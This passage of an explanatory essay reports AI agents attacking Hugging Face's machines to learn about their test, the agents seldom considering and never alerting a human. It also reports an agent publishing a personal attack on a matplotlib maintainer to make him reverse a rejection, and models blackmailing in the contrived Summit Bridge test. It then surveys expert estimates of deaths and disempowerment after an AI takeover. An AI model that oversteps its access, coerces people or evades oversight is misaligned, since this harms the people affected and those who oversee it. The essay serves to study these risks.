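None of these reasons involves hostility towards people or fear of being switched off. Some agents risked failing their own tasks to get information for the others, which would be strange if they cared most about their own survival. One researcher told METR that OpenAI had trained agents to cooperate in certain cases, which might explain why they took that risk.

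The agents weren't completely indifferent either. Many recognised that the attack was outside their task, and one refused to join because it considered the attack malicious. Another decided not to restart or delete Hugging Face's machines. A third vetoed a plan to email the owner of some data because it thought this would be manipulative.

But such doubts rarely changed what the agents did. One of them reasoned: "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." In about 1,300 transcripts, METR found only three to six cases in which an agent considered whether to alert a human, and no agent alerted one.

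This behavior is much closer to indifference than to hostility. The agents gave some weight to the harm they might do, but usually not enough to give up a better chance at a test score. They resemble the agent in Benson-Tilsen and Soares's third theorem, which takes a region's resources even though it cares a little about the region.

METR's conclusions about motives are uncertain. The investigators had six days at OpenAI and far more text than they could read, so they relied on GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse most of it. Other copies of GPT-5.6 Sol had taken part in the attack, and METR warns that the model sometimes described the agents too charitably. The investigation also didn't cover whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances.

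Lynch and colleagues describe a smaller incident in which a person did stand in an agent's way. The agent proposed a change to matplotlib, a free software library. When the maintainer rejected it, the agent published a personal attack on him to make him reverse his decision. The models at Summit Bridge used Kyle's affair in much the same way, but here no researcher had set up the situation to provoke a threat. The agent's owner may have influenced how it behaved, and a single case can't show how common such behaviour is.

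### Tests on AIs that still need people

A contrived scenario can show that a model is capable of blackmail, and researchers can learn what makes blackmail more or less likely by changing one sentence and running the scenario again. But it can't show how often models will blackmail people in ordinary use. Claude Opus 4's blackmail rate of 96% applies to one story, which gave the model a motive, the means and few alternatives. Real incidents aren't contrived, but public reports of them don't show how common such behavior is either, because they cover agents that attack a company and not the many that accept a refusal.

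We can also learn little from the tests about how an AI would act if it no longer needed people. Blackmail is useful to a model only because Kyle can still decide what happens to it. An AI that controlled its own computers and power supply could ignore him. The Hugging Face agents were a little closer to this situation, because they were trying to get information from the company and didn't need its goodwill. But even they stopped when people cut off their access or their runs ended.

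Good behaviour is just as hard to interpret. A model that refuses to let the executive die may care about him, or it may have learned that developers retrain models that harm people. Both kinds of model would pass the test, but only the first would have a reason to keep protecting people once nobody could retrain it. Researchers can't safely test this by giving a model control of every factory and power station on Earth, and if they only tell the model it has that control, it may not believe them.

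## How would people be treated under each outcome, and how likely is each?

No test can show what life would be like after an AI takeover, so forecasts depend on assumptions about what the AI would want. Estimates of how long each way of life could last depend on the same assumptions.

### Life under five outcomes

Under forced labour, the AI might dictate each repair to a power-line technician through an earpiece and check her work through a camera she wore. Like the well-fed slaves in Thompson's model, she would get enough food and medical care to keep her working. Her children would learn whichever trade was short of workers. Her retired father would get nothing unless the AI found that feeding him made her work better.

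To have a reason to enslave people, an AI would have to want something that they could still supply more cheaply than machines. The philosopher Bales (2024), in *AI takeover and human disempowerment*, says its abilities would have to fall in a "Goldilocks zone", where it could overpower people but still had something to gain from their labour or to fear from their resistance. He isn't sure this zone exists, because an AI able to overpower humanity might already do every job better. But an AI could be superb at hacking and strategy while its robots were still clumsy. Forced labour would end when robots became cheaper than people, or earlier if the workers rebelled and won. If robots replaced the workers, the technician's future would depend on what the AI did with people it had no use for.

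Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, said in 1970 that machines might keep people as pets "if we're lucky". The philosopher Morgan Luck quotes this in *Freedom, AI and God* (2024), along with a remark by Apple's co-founder Steve Wozniak that people "want to be the family pet and be taken care of all the time". Life as a pet might well be comfortable, with good food, excellent medicine and no work. But the AI would decide where people lived and how many children they had, and it might breed them over generations to suit its tastes, as people bred lapdogs from wolves.

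An AI would keep people as pets only if it were fond of them or enjoyed having them around, and they would be at risk if it found something it liked better. It could keep people as specimens without being fond of them, if it wanted to study them or sell them to someone else. A few thousand people might be enough for that, and recordings of their brains might do just as well. The specimens would be at risk if the AI had learned all it wanted to know.

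An AI that cared only slightly about people's survival might confine them to a small protected share of its resources. In the best version, which Bales describes, people keep most of the Earth while AIs take the rest of the galaxy. Daily life could then be much like today's, with elections, jobs and holidays. In worse, much more cramped versions, Ryan Greenblatt writes in Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, such an AI might boil the oceans and house the survivors in a shelter. It might also scan their brains and run them as *uploads*, digital copies of their minds. Uploads might take only a thousandth of the resources needed to preserve the Earth, so an AI with very weak concern for people might choose them.

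Confinement would last as long as the AI cared more about people than about what else it could do with their share. Bales adds that people could keep the Earth by threatening to retaliate with very destructive weapons. They would then be safe only until the AI found a way to disable the weapons.

Under neglect, the AI's industry could harm people as a side effect, but nobody would give them orders or hunt them. A farming family might lose its river to a chip factory upstream, and a few years later find the summers too hot for wheat. They could move, but millions of others would be moving too, and the habitable land would shrink as the machines spread. For this to happen, the AI would only have to be indifferent to people and pursue something whose production damaged the environment. Conditions might recover if its industry moved into space or stopped growing. Greenblatt thinks that an AI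 with all the power and no reason to keep people alive would eventually kill everyone as a by-product.

An AI that set out to kill people would have to see them as a threat, want what they occupied or have a goal that their deaths served. An engineered disease might kill most people within weeks, while attacks on ports and power stations would starve cities first. The killing might stop once the AI judged the survivors harmless. Greenblatt notes that the AI might also spare people to keep human allies during the transition.

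### Greenblatt's estimate

Greenblatt guesses that if misaligned AIs took over, about 50% of living people would die in expectation, with a 25% chance of human extinction. The 50% is an average across all the ways a takeover could go, so an even chance of everyone or nobody dying would give the same figure.

His definitions affect the figures. He counts people as dead if the AI changes them into very different people without their informed consent, for example by rewiring their brains to approve of it, but not if they willingly become uploads. He defines extinction as a takeover that leads to the death of every human within 300 years.

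The largest part of the estimate comes from industrial expansion. Greenblatt gives an 85% chance that the AI has at least a slight motive to keep people alive, either because it cares about them or because someone else would reward it for sparing them. He puts the chance that a slight motive wouldn't be enough at 20%, for instance because the AI was impatient or was racing other AIs. The chance that people have this protection and it works is therefore

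0.85 × 0.80 = 0.68

He also gives a 30% chance that the AI cares a good deal more, which he thinks reduces the 20% to about 15%. The chance that industry doesn't kill a large share of humanity then rises to 0.85 × 0.85 = 0.72, leaving a 28% chance that it does. He lowers this to 25% because the AI might not want to expand quickly. Everyone dies in 15 of those 25 percentage points. Deaths in the other cases bring the expected share of humanity killed by industry to about 30%.

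The takeover itself could also kill people. An AI might kill them to make victory more certain, or failed attempts by other AIs might kill millions. If industry doesn't cause extinction, Greenblatt expects the takeover to kill 25% of people on average, with a 5% chance that it kills everyone.

The smallest part covers AIs that actively want to kill people or do something to them that amounts to killing. An AI might come to want this because people feature so heavily in its training. Greenblatt thinks this is unlikely and gives it an 8% chance of causing many deaths, including a 4% chance of extinction.

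| Cause | Chance that everyone dies | Expected share of people killed |
|---|---|---|
| Industrial expansion | 15% | 30% |
| The takeover itself, if industry doesn't cause extinction | 5% | 25% |
| An active wish to harm people | 4% | No figure given |

If the three dangers are independent, the chance of extinction is

1 − (0.85 × 0.95 × 0.96) = 0.22

This is close to his 25%. He then estimates that if humanity survives, about 35% of people still die. His parts support this figure too. Without the extinctions, industry kills about 16% of people on average, the takeover about 21%, and an active wish to harm about 4%, which together come to 1 − (0.84 × 0.79 × 0.96) = 36%. The total is

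25% + (75% × 35%) = 51%

Greenblatt's figures imply a 55% chance that the AI has only a slight motive to spare people and a 30% chance that it has a strong one, which makes a small protected share more likely than generous care. He gives no estimate for forced labour or life as a pet.

### Why other estimates differ

Greenblatt's result depends heavily on his estimate of an 85% chance that an AI would care even a little. A commenter on his post puts that chance at no more than 10–15%. Using the commenter's figure in the same calculation raises the chance that industry kills most people from 28% to about 90%.

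The commenter gives only about 1% to the possibility that training makes an AI care about people. If training had produced real concern for people, the AI probably would not have taken over. An AI that did take over would more likely have learned a distorted version of that concern, and might fill its computers with simulated humans telling it "amazing work". Greenblatt's optimism requires a middle case in which training fails badly enough for the AI to seize power but leaves it with some concern for actual people. Christiano also considers this case plausible.

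Yudkowsky and Soares are nearly certain that everyone would die, because they think an AI is unlikely to care about people even slightly. Greenblatt agrees that people would die if an AI had no motive to spare them. But he thinks an AI is more likely to have such a motive, and calls the claim that everyone's death is "overwhelmingly likely" implausible.

In a reply to Greenblatt, John-Clark Levin argues that either very few people would die or nearly everyone would. He gives a 63% chance that superintelligence kills less than 1% of humanity, an 8% chance that it kills between 1% and 99%, and a 29% chance that it causes extinction or leaves a tiny remnant in zoo-like conditions. These figures cover all futures, including those without a takeover. Given a takeover, he expects about 89% of people to die, compared with Greenblatt's 50%.

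The 89% fits Levin's other figures if the 29% and the 8% are all takeovers and those in the smaller group kill half of humanity on average:

(29 + 4) ÷ 37 = 0.89

On this reading, almost all the futures with few deaths are ones in which AI never takes over. We can therefore infer little from Levin's figures about a bloodless takeover, except that he considers it very unlikely.

He argues that people would fight desperately if the oceans began to boil, so the AI would have to exterminate them or lose. This is plausible if people still have weapons. But an AI that had already disarmed them could ignore their protests, or guard them if it cared slightly about their survival.

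Levin also compares humanity to systems that hold out until they suddenly collapse. Hospitals keep deaths low in a pandemic until they run out of beds, and an army may protect civilians from massacre until it loses. He compares humanity to plane passengers too, since about half of fatal airliner accidents kill everyone on board. But unlike passengers in a single crash, people are spread across continents with different climates, food supplies and defences. The Black Death killed perhaps a third or more of Europe's population, which is the kind of partial catastrophe that Levin considers unlikely.

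His remaining argument is that an AI might not reason so calmly. He thinks today's systems usually defy people when they slip into a deluded or malicious persona, and that a future AI in such a state might kill people even if doing so would badly harm the AI itself. The villain personas that models adopted after training on insecure code support this worry, but the attack on Hugging Face doesn't, because investigators found that the agents were mainly seeking information about their test.

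All these numbers are judgements, because nobody has observed an AI takeover. Greenblatt calls his notes "pretty low-effort" and the subject very speculative. He thinks raising the estimate of expected deaths from 25% to 90% should hardly change what most people do about the risk, since even the survivors would lose control of the future.

### What kinds of power would people lose?

*Disempowerment* is the lasting loss of people's ability to shape their own future, whether or not they survive. Bales divides it into three kinds. *Domination* means AIs have illegitimate power over what people do. *Incapacitation* means people can no longer build good lives, because they lack things like food, shelter or the freedom to form relationships. *Disenfranchisement* means humanity has no say in how civilisation develops.

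An enslaved technician is dominated, and probably also incapacitated and disenfranchised. A family whose farm dries up because AIs neglect people is incapacitated, even if no AI gives them an order. People who keep the Earth while AIs settle the galaxy are disenfranchised, but they may still live well.

Bales argues that an AI could gain power without taking any from people. For example, a researcher who becomes rich by curing cancer also enables her patients to do more. An AI takeover is different because AIs that held effectively all power would leave humanity with no say in the future of civilisation, though they wouldn't necessarily ruin people's daily lives.

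Whether an advanced AI would treat people as a threat depends largely on how broad its goals are. Bales contrasts a trading system that must advise on a single trade within the next minute with one that always wants more money, with no limit on when or how it gets it. The second system has a reason to take everything people have and to treat even minor interference as a threat. He concludes that Bostrom and Yudkowsky have a fairly strong case if AIs are far more capable than people and have such unlimited goals, but he finds the arguments for those assumptions speculative.

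The differences between these losses matter when judging a forecast, because evidence that AIs will probably run most of civilisation isn't evidence that people will go hungry. A commenter on *The argument for near-term human disempowerment through AI*, a paper by the philosopher Leonard Dung, objects that it combines an acceptable loss of control with a much worse one.

### Could life under a kind AI be good?

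The philosopher Robert Sparrow thinks that being at an AI's mercy would be terrible even if the AI were friendly. He draws on Philip Pettit's view that people are free only if nobody has uncontrolled power to interfere in their choices. In Pettit's example, a horse isn't free even when its rider lets it wander wherever it likes, because the rider can pull on the reins at any moment.

Sparrow applies this to a superintelligence that always acts kindly. People could ask it for things and it might listen, but they couldn't make it obey. They also couldn't overthrow it the way citizens can overthrow a government that ignores them. However well it treated them, they would be pets with reason to please their owner, which Sparrow considers a form of slavery. He uses the word more broadly than most people do, since a slave in his sense might never work.

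Luck replies that the same argument would make the existence of God a bad thing. An all-powerful God could interfere in anyone's life, and no one could remove God from power. People who would welcome a perfectly good God therefore can't consistently believe that domination is always bad.

Luck also imagines a future in which people grow decadent and decide to destroy every alien civilisation that might threaten their luxury. A friendly AI that could never act against human interests would let them do it. Luck prefers an AI that could overrule people and would stop them. He concludes that people should want as much freedom as possible, but not so much that nobody could stop them from doing something terrible. He compares this to the power parents have over their children, which the children can't control, and thinks children would be worse off without it.

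Comparing an AI to God or to a parent does little to justify trusting a real one. Luck's God is good by definition, but people would have to judge an AI by its behaviour, which it could fake. Children grow up, and a court can remove them from cruel parents, but nobody could remove people from the rule of a superintelligence. Luck isn't confident that a friendly AI would be the right kind of ruler. His argument does show that losing freedom needn't make life under an AI bad overall, though Sparrow's shows that even a happy life would be insecure, because it would depend on the AI never changing its mind.

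### Outcomes worse than death

Some writers worry about futures in which people or other sentient beings suffer so much that death would be better. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Artificial Intelligence and Its Implications for Future Suffering* (2014) warns that a rogue AI might place no value on preventing the suffering of weaker creatures. It leaves open whether a future with a rogue AI would contain more suffering than other futures.

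Greenblatt names threats between powerful agents as one way people could end up being tortured. Suppose one AI cares about humans and another holds ten million of them captive. The second AI threatens to torture its captives unless the first gives up half its territory. If the first AI refuses, the second may carry out the threat so that others will believe it next time. It might also torture people because a third AI paid it to.

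People are useful as hostages only if someone powerful cares what happens to them. A hostile AI could therefore have a reason to hurt people if other AIs cared enough to give up resources for humanity's survival. People would be safe from such threats if no one powerful cared about them, but they would be exposed to nearly every other danger.

Greenblatt thinks these outcomes are unlikely, because it's unclear why anyone would go to such trouble over a small, powerless group. The threat also requires a conflict between powerful agents, and the AI that cares about people might make threats pointless by never giving in to them. He gives no separate probability for outcomes worse than death. Most other arguments about takeover concern an indifferent AI, which would have no more reason to cause pain than to prevent it.

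In *Thoughts on AI pause*, Vinding objects to discussions that consider only two outcomes, in which humanity either loses control and dies out or keeps control and all is well. Vinding's main concern is reducing suffering, which human control doesn't guarantee because the people in control could be cruel.

### Rulers who no longer need their subjects

An AI might obey a small group of people who used it to rule everyone else. This wouldn't be an AI takeover, and Greenblatt's figures leave it out. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) says it is reasonable to fear that superintelligence could make totalitarian rule last, because it would give governments enormous powers of coercion and manipulation. The paper adds that if only America had superintelligence, the technology could help a dictator gain power there too.

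Human rulers have always depended on other people. In August 1991, members of an elite Soviet unit refused to storm the Russian parliament, and the attempted coup collapsed within days. Autonomous weapons might have carried out the order. The Center on Long-Term Risk observes that a computer, unlike a king, can reprogram its servants to want to obey, so a government of machines would be unlikely to fall to a revolt from within. A dictator whose soldiers and officials were all machines might gain similar protection.

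A ruler whose machines did all the work would also lose Olson's reason for sparing subjects, which is that they produce next year's taxes. Countries that live on oil give some idea of what could follow. Qatar's rulers share a good deal of their wealth with citizens, but in Equatorial Guinea the ruling family has grown rich while much of the population has stayed poor. Both governments can fund themselves without taxing most people's work, so people's welfare depends more on what the rulers choose to do.

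Human rulers also have motives that an indifferent AI lacks. They may want admiration, revenge or servants who bow to them, so they might keep slaves for prestige long after robots became cheaper. But they also care about the future of their families and friends, and often of a nation or religion, which makes them less likely to let everyone die. Such a regime might end when the ruler died, unless the ruler had told the machines to keep enforcing the same orders.

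### Neglect and servitude that no AI intends

People could also lose their influence without a dictator or a hostile machine. *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Kulveit and colleagues, argues that ordinary trends and incentives could slowly erode human influence over the systems that run society, even without any single dramatic advance in AI.

Suppose a delivery company replaces its drivers with AI because its competitors have already done so. The drivers no longer pay income tax, so the government depends more on taxes from companies that own AI systems. When it has to choose between a hospital and a power line for a data centre, it now has more reason to build the power line. Each decision makes sense to the people who take it, but after thousands of such decisions the former drivers may have neither wages nor much influence over the government.

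*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) describes such a path, in which capable AI comes into widespread use and people lose their jobs and can't afford what they need to survive. Their lives would resemble those of people neglected by a superintelligence, although no AI would have seized power. Since no single system causes the harm, making each AI safer might not prevent it. The paper puts more weight on managing how AI enters society and making sure people's basic needs are met.

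Servitude could develop in a similar way. A company might offer meals and a bed to people who worked twelve hours a day on tasks its robots still did badly, while software monitored them constantly. If all employers offered the same terms and the government had stopped protecting workers, anyone who left would go hungry. Nobody would hold these workers by force, but their days might look much like the enslaved technician's. They too would lose their place once robots could do the remaining tasks.

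*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of gradual scenarios, says that they assume technology will keep advancing without interruption while people lose power. That assumption could fail, because millions of people without wages would buy less, which might leave companies with less money for new data centres, and voters could tax or ban the systems that had replaced them. Kulveit and colleagues also think people could prevent this loss of power, but only with a major effort that included regulation and international coordination. Voters would have to demand that effort while governments still depended on them.
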